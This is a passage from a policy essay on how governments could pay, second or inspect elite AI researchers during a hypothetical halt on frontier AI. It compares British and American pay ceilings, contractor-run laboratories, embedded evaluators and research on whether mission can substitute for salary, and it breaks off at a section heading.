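| Current pay | About $100 a month at mid-level (National Research Council) | Over $1 million a year on average at frontier companies, and tens of millions for a few |
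| Employer's finances | Institutes had lost most of their state funding | Companies can raise or earn billions of dollars |
| Best legal alternative | Business at home, or a Western university for the strongest | A rival company, or finance at about $2.5 million a year |
| Moving abroad | Rare, and tightly controlled at nuclear weapons laboratories | Mostly unrestricted |
| Effect of a move to a rich democracy | Acceptable to the donors | Could defeat the purpose if frontier work is legal there |
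| Appeal of the approved work | Brought back equipment, travel and foreign colleagues | Often means less compute and fewer chances to publish |
| Who pays the other costs | Russia covered housing, health benefits and buildings (Alessi and Lehman) | The government running the programme |
| What an illegal buyer needs besides expertise | Weapons material, components and manufacturing equipment | Possibly a few chips, once training is cheap |
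| Number of people | 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists (GAO) | About 150 to 5,000 |

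## Government pay limits and arrangements in which others pay

An international halt might lower the cost of an elite researcher to $2.5 million a year, but most governments would still have no ordinary way to pay that much. Public bodies usually have a *pay ceiling*, a legal or administrative maximum for each employee. The ordinary limits for AI experts in Britain and the United States are both just under $200,000 a year. To go higher, a government has to change its rules, use an exception or get somebody else to pay.

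### How Britain reaches £145,000

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, and its technical staff are civil servants. AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job advertisement with a deadline in July 2026, offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary consists of a civil service base and a "technical allowance":

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
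|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The base is the same at levels 6 and 7, so the rise between them comes entirely from the allowance. AISI's *Careers* page says that the allowance arrives in the same paycheck as the base and that staff can spend it as they like. The main difference is that the government makes pension contributions only on the base. It contributes 28.97%, or about £21,600 a year at the top level. Contributing on the full £145,000 would cost it another £20,400 a year.

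For years, public bodies needed a Treasury minister's approval to offer a salary of £150,000 or more, which may explain why AISI's pay scale stops at £145,000. The average employee of OpenAI's British subsidiary cost 16 times that much in 2025. AISI could pay 150 people £145,000 each for less than half of what Matt Deitke reportedly earns in a year at Meta.

AISI has more freedom over whom it hires than over what it pays. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor visas. Some posts need security vetting, though, and the highest level of vetting usually requires ten years' residence in Britain.

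### American ceilings and exceptions

The General Schedule sets pay for most white-collar federal employees in the United States. Its highest basic rate was about $163,000 in 2025, and agencies add a supplement in expensive areas. In 2026, basic pay plus the supplement cannot exceed $197,200 in any area. In San Francisco, employees in the top grade reach that limit long before the grade's last step. Agencies can also pay recruitment bonuses, but an employee's total pay for the year generally cannot exceed $253,100.

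An agency can ask to exceed the usual pay limits by designating a job as a "critical position", which can pay up to $253,100, or more if the president approves. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, can pay a handful of people up to one and a half times $253,100, or about $380,000. In theory, a president could approve $10 million for a critical position, but the power is meant for modest exceptions.

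The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, is the closest American equivalent of AISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose maximum pay is about the same as the General Schedule's. The US Tech Force, a programme announced in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for up to two years, advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

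Congress could raise the pay ceiling for a few hundred AI researchers at a cost that would be small by federal standards. But an agency has no shares to offer, so it would have to match in cash what companies pay mostly in equity. It would also have to defend each salary in public.

### Shares, vetting and delay

A researcher willing to accept $197,200 might still be unable to take the job. Federal law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, with an exception for small holdings. Shares in a frontier company are an obvious conflict for someone who leaves it to join an AI agency. Unvested shares count too, because the conflict arises when the researcher receives the award rather than when it vests.

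Suppose a researcher holds $20 million in vested shares and $12 million in unvested ones. They can sell the vested shares if the company is listed or arranges a sale, and can often postpone the capital gains tax by putting the money into diversified funds or government bonds. They cannot sell the unvested shares. The company could let those vest early, but doing so as a reward for entering government might break a separate law against outside pay for government work. Without early vesting, the researcher gives up $12 million. Over a two-year appointment, that is $6 million a year, or 30 times the federal salary.

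Other restrictions last after the job ends. Former officials may not represent a company to the government on specific matters they handled in office. This rule may hardly affect a researcher who goes back to training models, but one who evaluated a company's model for the government and then joins that company to deal with regulators could be barred from much of the new job.

Hiring is also slow. Even the faster routes, which skip the usual competition, typically take three to six months. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Applicants generally must be citizens, but 59% of the people who earned AI-related doctorates at American universities in 2022 were not. Past drug use can also disqualify applicants. A government could avoid most of the wait by vetting a reserve of willing researchers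 in advance, but this would not resolve the conflict over shares.

Special government employees, who serve for no more than 130 days in any 365, face looser rules. They may keep drawing a salary from an outside employer, even for days when the government also pays them. They still need a waiver to work on matters that affect their holdings. The waiver removes the legal risk, but the official still stands to gain from the decision. David Sacks, who advised the Trump White House on AI and cryptocurrency, served on these terms and received such waivers.

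### Laboratories run by contractors

The United States already pays thousands of weapons scientists without putting them on the civil service pay scale. It owns the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories but hires contractors to run them. The Department of Energy sets their mission and funds them, and the contractors employ the scientists. Both laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), as are the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and centers run by the RAND Corporation and the nonprofit MITRE.

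Contractors can pay more than agencies, but the government limits how much of an employee's pay they can charge to it. In 2025 the limit was about $670,000, which is more than three times the General Schedule ceiling but about a quarter of what elite AI researchers might earn in finance. At that rate, 500 researchers would cost $335 million a year.

The law caps only what the contractor can charge the government for pay, so the contractor may pay more from its own funds. Agency heads can also make narrow exceptions for scientists, engineers and other specialists whose skills the agency needs. An exception for elite AI researchers could therefore allow pay of $2.5 million, or even $10 million, without a new pay law. Congress would still have to provide the money, and a court or auditor might question whether an exception for 500 people was narrow.

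Conflict-of-interest rules are lighter at FFRDCs too, because most of those that bind federal employees do not apply to contractors. FFRDCs also employ a larger share of citizens with security clearances than technology companies do. An existing national laboratory is probably the easiest place for a government to employ frontier researchers itself, though the government would still have to buy the chips.

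### Borrowing people whose employers keep paying

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, nonprofit or FFRDC can lend someone to a federal agency for up to two years, with one extension of up to two more. The agency directs the person's work, and the two sides negotiate who pays. The lender can cover the whole salary, or a charitable foundation can give the lender the money. AISI also takes people on secondment.

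For-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, cannot lend people under the American law. A company researcher would have to resign, join an eligible organisation and work there for at least 90 days before being lent. A foundation could set up a nonprofit that paid such people $2.5 million a year and lent them to the government. The nonprofit would owe a 21% tax on the part of each salary above $1 million, or $315,000 per researcher, and would have to show that the pay was reasonable. Either side can end the loan at any time, so the lender might recall its experts during a crisis.

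Agencies can borrow a company's employee by appointing them as an expert or consultant, who may waive government pay and keep a company salary. A full-time appointee can serve for two years, and one called in only when needed can serve indefinitely. Regulations forbid these appointees to do the work of the agency's regular employees, so they are limited to advice and special projects.

The arrangement has a precedent in the "dollar-a-year men" of the two world wars. American law restricted the government's use of unpaid volunteers, so executives accepted a dollar a year from it while their companies continued to pay them. In January 1942 Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, defended the practice before a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman, arguing that men on high salaries had mortgages and other commitments they could not meet on government pay. The committee thought the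 men would find it hard to forget who was paying them, especially as many of their companies held large war contracts, but Nelson kept them on.

Both sides had a point, because the board needed people who understood how to convert factories, and most of them worked for the companies it had to direct. An agency overseeing AI would have a worse version of this problem, since only a few companies employ people who have trained a frontier model.

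Lending researchers to the government is also expensive for their companies. A working year has about 260 days, so a company that keeps paying a $10 million salary to a researcher who serves 130 days as a special government employee is in effect giving the government $5 million of work. Lending 500 researchers on those terms would cost companies $2.5 billion a year. They might lend a few out of patriotism, or to learn early how officials think. On a larger scale, the government would probably have to make lending researchers a condition of a licence.

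Reserve commissions require less time. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology figures lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer at OpenAI. The Army expected about 120 hours a year from each, or three weeks of full-time work, for which a new lieutenant colonel earns roughly $7,000. This gives the Army advice at almost no cost, but the officers kept their company jobs and work there for the rest of the year.

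| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | What a top researcher could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of AISI | British government | AISI | £145,000 |
| US federal employee | The agency | The agency | $197,200, or $253,100 in a critical position |
| Contractor-run laboratory or other FFRDC | Government, through the contractor | The contractor, on a mission the agency sets | About $670,000 charged to the government, more with an exception |
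| Loan from a nonprofit or university | The lender, the agency or a foundation | The agency | Existing pay |
| Unpaid expert from a company | The company | The agency, within limits | Existing pay, including shares |
| Army Reserve officer | The company, plus a small Army salary | The Army, for about 120 hours a year | Existing pay plus about $7,000 |

### Companies that pay while outsiders inspect

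The cheapest arrangement for taxpayers is to leave researchers with their current employers. A government could license a few companies as approved institutions, let them pay what they like and require them to admit inspectors. The companies would keep paying the $5 billion a year for 500 researchers. If each of five companies had 100 inspectors, and each inspector cost $400,000 a year in pay, vetting and equipment, inspection would cost $200 million a year, or 4% of the researchers' pay.

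The companies could cover that as well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant and recovers nearly all of its budget in fees from the industry. The inspectors remain government employees, so no plant can choose or dismiss its inspectors.

The government would save more than the public would. If a licence protected a company from competition, its customers might pay higher prices, and some of the extra revenue would go to researchers. Company researchers would also remain loyal to an employer that benefits from faster progress, and many would own shares in the company.

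American oversight of AI is much weaker than a licence. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

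At a meeting with officials in December, the companies in the accord promised to set up in-house safety teams and appoint outside auditors for their models before the end of the year, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee of each board should have met to review compliance. The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of these milestones covers where researchers work or what happens when they leave, which an approved institution would have to report.

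Anthropic has gone further on its own by promising outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). It made the promise as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will embed evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

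Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch models being trained, follow the decisions behind them, talk to staff and report incidents. The consulting company Accenture was the first to sign up, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. If Anthropic spent $1 billion over that period entirely on evaluators at $500,000 a year each, it could pay for 400 of them. That would be about 3% of what the company spends on its own staff.

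In October Anthropic began giving similar access to METR, the nonprofit that had already studied its rate of progress. The six-person team has company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six people cannot follow the work of more than 5,000, but they might be enough to check the company's main safety claims, which is a narrower job than supervising researchers.

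People in these posts could notice a team working on a forbidden method, and they would know when a specialist resigned. They could not see what the specialist did next, or what a researcher did at home with a small cluster of chips. A government relying on licensed companies would still need a way to track people outside those companies.

Embedded evaluators may also have no effect on what a company does. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which does such testing itself, warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The accord and Anthropic's promises both leave the final decision with the company, whereas under a licence the government could stop a training run.

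### Cash or shares for evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The argument for paying in cash rather than equity applies equally to a company's own risk staff, who decide whether a model is safe enough to release and are usually paid partly in shares.

Suppose a risk evaluator at a company owns $2.5 million of its shares and finds a problem. Reporting it would delay a model and lower the share price by 10%, costing the evaluator $250,000. If they keep quiet, a disaster might make the shares worthless. Reporting is the better financial choice for them only if the chance of that disaster is above 10%. The public would want the problem reported even if the chance were 1% or much lower, because most of the damage would fall on people who own no shares. An evaluator paid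 in cash has no shares to lose in either case, so they can report the problem without losing money.

Shares give evaluators a reason to care about the company's long-term survival, but the example shows how weak that reason is when a delay would probably cause a loss soon and the disaster is improbable. Replacing shares with cash could also make recruitment harder. About two-thirds of average pay at Anthropic is in shares, some $850,000 a year, and a candidate who expects the share price to double will not see $850,000 in cash as a fair exchange. The company might have to offer more or accept weaker evaluators. It can afford the cash, since it could sell the same shares to investors. The shortage of good people is harder to solve, and a rule that drove the best evaluators into other jobs could do more harm than the bias it removed.

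A compromise would be to pay evaluators partly in a fund of technology shares that excludes their employer. They would share in an AI boom without gaining much from one company's release. The fund would still fall if they found something that frightened investors about the whole industry, but their report would usually affect it far less than it would affect their employer's share price.

Paying an evaluator in cash leaves a different conflict of interest, because the payer can stop paying. Accenture holds a contract that Anthropic funds directly, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A critical report could put both relationships at risk. Financial auditing had the same weakness. Rules barred Arthur Andersen's auditors from owning shares in the energy company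 Enron, but in 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. Andersen approved misleading accounts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better than its own, and that neither exists yet. Factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence for pooling. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories to be assigned pollution auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and their readings were spot-checked. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the money alone mattered.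 Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model.

Philanthropy can supply some independent money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, roughly what Anthropic spends on staff in four days. A levy on licensed companies could raise far more. A government agency could collect the levy, assign evaluators to companies and set the evaluators' pay outside the General Schedule, as Congress already allows the main American banking regulators to do for their staff.

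An evaluator who hopes to join a company for $1.28 million a year would still have a reason not to annoy it. The agency could bar evaluators, for a year after they leave, from working for any company they had inspected. If they could earn $500,000 elsewhere that year, making up the difference would cost $780,000 per person. If a fifth of 400 evaluators left each year, the annual total would be about $62 million.

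## How far mission and status replace pay

An approved institution that cannot match company pay can hope that researchers will accept less because they like its work, its reputation or its people. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a top package of £145,000, about 6% of what the average employee of OpenAI's British subsidiary cost in 2025. To recruit someone on that average, AISI would need its work, reputation and people to be worth £2.16 million a year more to them than OpenAI's, which is 94% of their pay. For Matt Deitke, the difference would have to be worth 99.7% of the pay Meta reportedly gave him.

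A halt would narrow the pay gap but not close it. A contractor-run American laboratory paying $670,000 would still offer 73% less than the $2.5 million a researcher might earn in finance, and mission and status would have to make up the difference.

### What scientists give up

Comparing different scientists makes it hard to see how much salary they give up for freedom, because the best ones tend to get both more freedom and more money. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) avoided this problem by comparing multiple job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. Firms that let their scientists publish paid 25% less on average. The gap remained when he left out university jobs, but it appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person.

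Cutting £2.3 million by a quarter leaves about £1.7 million, still 12 times AISI's top package of £145,000. An institution would need nearly ten benefits as valuable as publishing, each cutting the remaining pay by a quarter, to get down to that figure.

Scientists vary widely in how much pay they would give up to publish. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering to choose between industry jobs that allowed publishing and better-paid ones that did not. Some were unwilling to give up publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, a similar survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, some would have given it up for no extra pay. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more money to stop publishing. Those who saw papers mainly as a route to a better job wanted less than those who hoped to advance knowledge.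 Both surveys asked about hypothetical jobs, so they are weaker evidence than the real job offers Stern studied.

People who choose industry may also be less willing to give up pay for freedom. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared less about academic science and more about salary and access to resources. Researchers at frontier companies have already chosen industry, so estimates of the pay cut that scientists in general would accept are probably too high for them.

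The evidence closest to AI comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked publications to American census records on the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers. In 2021, earnings for the top 1% were $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The university figure was about a fifth of the industry figure, down from about half in 2001.

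Many top academics give up less than 80% of their potential pay, because they could not have got the best-paid industry jobs. Researchers who left universities permanently saw their earnings rise 63% more than those of similar researchers who moved between universities. That suggests the typical leaver would have earned about 39% less by staying in academia. Those who stayed may have liked academic life more, or had worse offers.

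As the pay gap widened, industry's share of AI researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Universities still kept nearly a third, a large share given what some of those researchers could have earned in industry, but the data end before the bidding of 2025. They also omit most consulting income, so they somewhat understate academics' earnings.

### Mission and public spirit

Some field experiments have tested whether workers accept less pay from an employer with a good cause. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List advertised data-entry jobs in American cities, varying the wage and whether the advertisement mentioned the firm's charitable work. Mentioning it attracted 25% more applicants, about the same increase as raising the wage by 36%, so an employer that mentioned such work could have paid roughly 26% less than one that didn't and attracted the same number. Vanessa Burbano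 ran similar experiments in online labour markets and found that workers asked for less pay after learning about an employer's social programmes, and that the best performers gave up the most.

The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modeled in 2005 what an employer gains from workers who share its aims. A worker's effort raises the chance that a project succeeds, and the employer pays a bonus only for success. If success is worth $8 million to the employer, and achieving a given chance of success costs the worker $5 million times the square of that chance, the employer's best offer to an ordinary worker is a $4 million bonus, which produces a 40% chance of success. For a worker who values success itself at $2 million, the best offer falls to $3 million and the chance of success rises to 50%.

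Competition increases the saving from motivation. If a rival offers a job that would leave either worker $1.8 million better off after the cost of effort, the employer has to promise a bonus of $6 million to the ordinary worker and $4 million to the motivated one. Each dollar of motivation then reduces the bonus by a dollar instead of 50 cents.

The motivated worker values success at $2 million only if they share the employer's mission. If they like the rival's mission just as much, the employer saves nothing on pay. This is a serious problem for a government trying to hire from Anthropic, since many people there already think their job is the best in the world for making AI safe.

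Higher pay might in theory put off the public-spirited people a government most wants. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested this during a recruitment drive for public jobs in Mexico. They randomly assigned the salary announced at each recruitment site and tested applicants' intelligence, personality and motivation. The sample covered 1,920 people in 106 localities, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. Higher pay attracted more able applicants who were no less drawn to public work, made people more likely to accept a job, and helped fill posts in unattractive places.

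In an experiment with jobs paying a few hundred dollars a month, the number of people willing to work rose about 2% for each 1% increase in pay. If that relationship held at every level, an employer paying 71% of the market rate would attract half as many people as one paying the full rate. At 6% of the market rate, AISI would attract about 20 of the 5,000 technical staff at frontier companies. These estimates go far beyond what the experiment tested, but they give some idea of how steeply recruitment could fall.

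In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues varied the recruitment posters for a new health job. Some posters stressed career prospects and others service to the community. The career posters drew some less public-spirited applicants, but the people hired through them were as public-spirited as those hired through the service posters, and more talented. They also visited 29% more households, and child malnutrition fell by 25% in the areas they served. Pay was the same for both groups, so the experiment is evidence about ambition and only indirectly about salaries.

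In an experiment in Uganda by Erika Deserranno, describing a new health job as more lucrative made people think it did less for the community. It also discouraged applications from the most socially motivated people, who stayed longest and performed best. Applicants knew little about the job, so they used the pay to guess what it was like. A new AI institute offering $3 million a year might give the same impression, though probably less so if researchers could talk to people who already worked there.

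Status can motivate people cheaply too. Ashraf, Bandiera and Kelsey Jack recruited hairdressers in Lusaka to sell condoms and rewarded some with stars on a public display. Those hairdressers sold about twice as many packs as those who received a cash margin on each sale. But the cash margin was small, and the hairdressers kept their ordinary income.

### Ordinary salaries and AI pay

None of the people studied were choosing between a public job and millions of dollars. Whether the results apply to elite AI researchers depends on whether people value a mission at a fixed sum or a fixed share of their pay. Someone who gives up a quarter of a $100,000 salary gives up $25,000. If the same mission were worth $25,000 to a researcher earning $3 million, it would replace less than 1% of their pay.

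Wealth makes a large pay cut easier to accept. Suppose a researcher has $40 million invested and can spend 4% of it a year, or $1.6 million. Moving from a $3 million job to AISI's top package, worth about $190,000, reduces what they have each year from $4.6 million to $1.8 million, a cut of 61%. With $100 million invested, the cut is 40%, close to the 39% that the typical AI academic declined to take. A researcher this rich could also retire, so they would have to value the mission enough to choose it over leisure as well as over a job at Meta.

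| Comparison | Pay cut | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists' jobs with and without publishing (Stern) | 25% | Offers made to the same person |
| Data-entry jobs with and without a charitable message | 26% | Number of applicants |
| Staying in a university instead of moving to industry (Akcigit and colleagues) | 39% | Earnings of AI researchers who left |
| Top 1% in universities and in industry (Akcigit and colleagues) | 80% | Different people, so not a measured sacrifice |
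| Contractor-run laboratory and finance | 73% | Cut needed after a halt |
| AISI and OpenAI's British subsidiary | 94% | Cut needed now |

### Researchers who turned Meta down

Refusals of Meta's offers in 2025 look like much stronger evidence that mission can replace pay. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that his colleagues found it easy to refuse because the best they could do at Meta was make money, while at Anthropic they could affect humanity's future. Anthropic is reported to have publicly declined to match Meta's pay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is reported to have said that some things matter more than money.

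Most of the people who refused also had shares. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in its March 2025 funding round and nearly $1 trillion by July 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). Suppose a researcher held $5 million of unvested shares at the earlier valuation and refused $20 million from Meta. Ignoring dilution from new shares, the researcher's shares would have been worth about $80 million by July 2026, four times Meta's offer.

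The researcher could not have known that. They needed the share price to quadruple to break even, and it had already more than tripled in about a year. Some people must have refused because they expected to get richer by staying, others because they believed in the work, and many for both reasons. An outsider would need to know each person's shareholding and expectations to tell how much money they thought they were giving up.

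Andrew Tulloch's case has the same problem on a larger scale. According to Calcalistech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit*, Meta tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab, the startup he co-founded, and then courted more than a dozen of its engineers. The startup's chief executive, Mira Murati, said in July 2025 that nobody had accepted. Fortune (2026) reports that the startup was valued at $12 billion at the time and was discussing a valuation of $50 billion by the end of the year. Tulloch's stake is not public, but a 3% stake would have been worth $360 million at the first valuation and $1.5 billion at the second, which is the reported maximum of Meta's offer to him.

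Tulloch joined Meta a few months later and left in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models, but that his reason for leaving was unclear. He then went to Anthropic to work on making models cheaper to train and run, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026). The move may have been a financial sacrifice, because Meta's stock grants to its 2025 recruits could take more than the usual four years to vest, as *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* notes. But Anthropic was about to list its shares, and nobody outside the company knows what it gave him.

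Other refusals at the startup did not last either. Luke Metz, another co-founder, left for OpenAI in January 2026 and went to Meta that August. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. A famous founder, close colleagues and a great deal of investors' money held the group together for a few months, but a government overseeing dangerous expertise might need to keep researchers for decades.

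People who move into government are better evidence, because they get no shares there. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined AISI as its research director. Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's alignment team, joined the American institute that became CAISI. All three almost certainly could have earned more at a company.

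These three cases show that some very capable people will take government pay, but all three people joined before the 2025 bidding for researchers, when the pay gap was smaller. They also specialised in safety or governance, so government work was close to what they already wanted to do, and they could return to a company later. Someone earning OpenAI's average British pay would give up about £4.3 million by spending two years at AISI, but might recover some of it later if the experience made them more valuable. An approved institution could not offer that chance to return if it meant to keep people away from frontier companies permanently.

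### Who stays and who leaves

Company-wide data avoid the problem of picking famous cases. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of them for each one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, which had made the largest offers. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

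These ratios reflect growth more than loyalty. A company that loses 100 people and hires 2,200 has a ratio of 22. If it only replaced the people it lost, the ratio would fall to 1, even though its staff were no more likely to leave.

In the profile data that 宁明亮Seerning cites, Meta hired slightly fewer research scientists than it lost. These data cover a narrower group than Zeki's and a later period, the year to August 2026, so both could be right. In the same data, the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers is 0.8 years, mostly because of hiring rather than departures. If a company grows by 150% in a year and nobody leaves, 60% of its staff are newcomers, so its median tenure is under a year.

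A more serious problem is that the Anthropic figures seem inconsistent with the rest of the data. Newcomers make up nearly three-quarters of the company's researchers, which, with growth of 150%, would mean that about a third of the earlier researchers had left. Yet in the same data, the highest annual loss among four frontier companies is Meta's, at 19%. The data come from profiles that people write and update themselves, so the numbers are probably too rough for precise comparisons.

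Retention is a better measure of how far mission and status replace pay. The investment firm SignalFire found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, against 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to Fortune (2025). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. These figures predate Meta's largest offers.

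Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations had both risen about three and a half times since early 2024, so share prices do not obviously explain the 13-point difference between them. Anthropic's reputation for safety may explain some of it, but so may its smaller size or a belief that its shares had further to rise. Even if mission explains the whole difference, both employers paid extremely well, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether researchers would move to a job paying £145,000.

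### What an approved institution could offer

*Influence on safety* costs little money, but a government has to give up some control to provide it. A researcher who can delay the release of a dangerous model has real influence, unlike one whose reports ministers ignore. AISI tests models with companies' cooperation and has no general power to block their release. Giving it that power might attract more researchers than doubling the technical allowance would. The effect would be limited to senior staff, because 5,000 people cannot all have a large say in the same few decisions.

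Prestige has a similar limit. A fellowship for 150 people could become an honour, and the government could provide the ceremonies and titles at little cost. If the fellowship admitted everyone with dangerous skills, membership would mean only that the government considered a person risky. But keeping it selective would mean rejecting some of the people the government most wanted to supervise.

Researchers often follow colleagues. Nolan reports that after John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers soon joined him. The first recruits are therefore valuable for the colleagues they attract as well as for their own work. Suppose each of 50 researchers wants $3 million a year to join an empty institute but $2 million to join one with ten respected colleagues. Paying the first ten $3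 million and the other 40 $2 million costs $110 million a year, compared with $150 million if everyone got $3 million. The first ten might object if their higher pay ended with their contracts, and if several left together, the others would want more money or leave too.

Institutions can also offer the right to publish at little cost, unless the research is dangerous. The MIRI draft agreement would forbid publishing banned research, and a secret frontier project could hardly let its staff describe their methods. Work on testing models or making them safer is easier to share. Companies have made the right to publish more attractive by publishing less. In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, was urging academics to publish openly and stay away from large technology companies.

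DeepMind's recent history suggests that being able to publish matters to researchers, but perhaps not very much. More of its staff left as it tightened its publication rules, which included a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and that the company then suddenly asked them to build products. But 60% of the people who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, none of which is known for letting researchers publish its best methods. Current and former staff also mentioned cash offers, low morale and shares in companies about to go public.

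Compute is the most expensive attraction other than pay. If a quarter of the $22.4 billion a year Anthropic spent on compute supported the work of 2,000 researchers, each had $2.8 million of compute a year, more than twice what the average employee cost. Giving 500 researchers the same amount would cost $1.4 billion a year, more than paying them finance-level salaries after a halt. Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million, or about five days of Anthropic's compute spending.

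A government should buy this much compute only if it wants the experiments. A researcher might value $2.8 million of compute only as much as $500,000 of extra pay, and the extra pay would then be far cheaper. Compute is also not enough to keep people. DeepMind has access to Google's data centres and still lost many of its best-known researchers.

### When the mission is to build AI

The mission that helps the government recruit some researchers would deter many elite ones, because they most want to build more capable AI. Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their successors. A halt would almost certainly ban that work. Someone who cares about it would see a post in an approved institution as a loss, and might refuse the post even at full market pay.

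An approved institution that still did frontier research could attract such people, perhaps at a discount if it had enough compute. It would appeal less to researchers who think the work should stop. In the week Tulloch left Meta, an Anthropic researcher resigned out of fear that the company and its rivals were racing to build something they might not be able to control, 凤凰网 reports. The researcher gave up at least a salary, two months before Anthropic's listing. They might accept a modest government salary to help stop the race, but probably not to continue it.

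Concern for others can raise the pay a researcher wants. Someone who plans to give away most of what they earn may think that donating $3 million a year to malaria prevention would do more good than working at AISI. Anthropic matches employees' donations, which strengthens the argument for staying there.

The researchers a mission attracts may be the ones a government least needs to pay. Suppose that 100 of 500 elite researchers are so worried about AI that they would work on safety for $200,000 a year, while the other 400 want $10 million. Hiring all 500 would then cost $4.02 billion instead of $5 billion, about 20% less. But those 100 are unlikely to build a dangerous model in secret whether or not the government employs them.

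## Security motives, penalties and limits on leaving

A national emergency can attract people whom a safety mission would not, including those who most want to build the technology. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, hired many of the world's best physicists at roughly their previous pay.

### What Los Alamos paid

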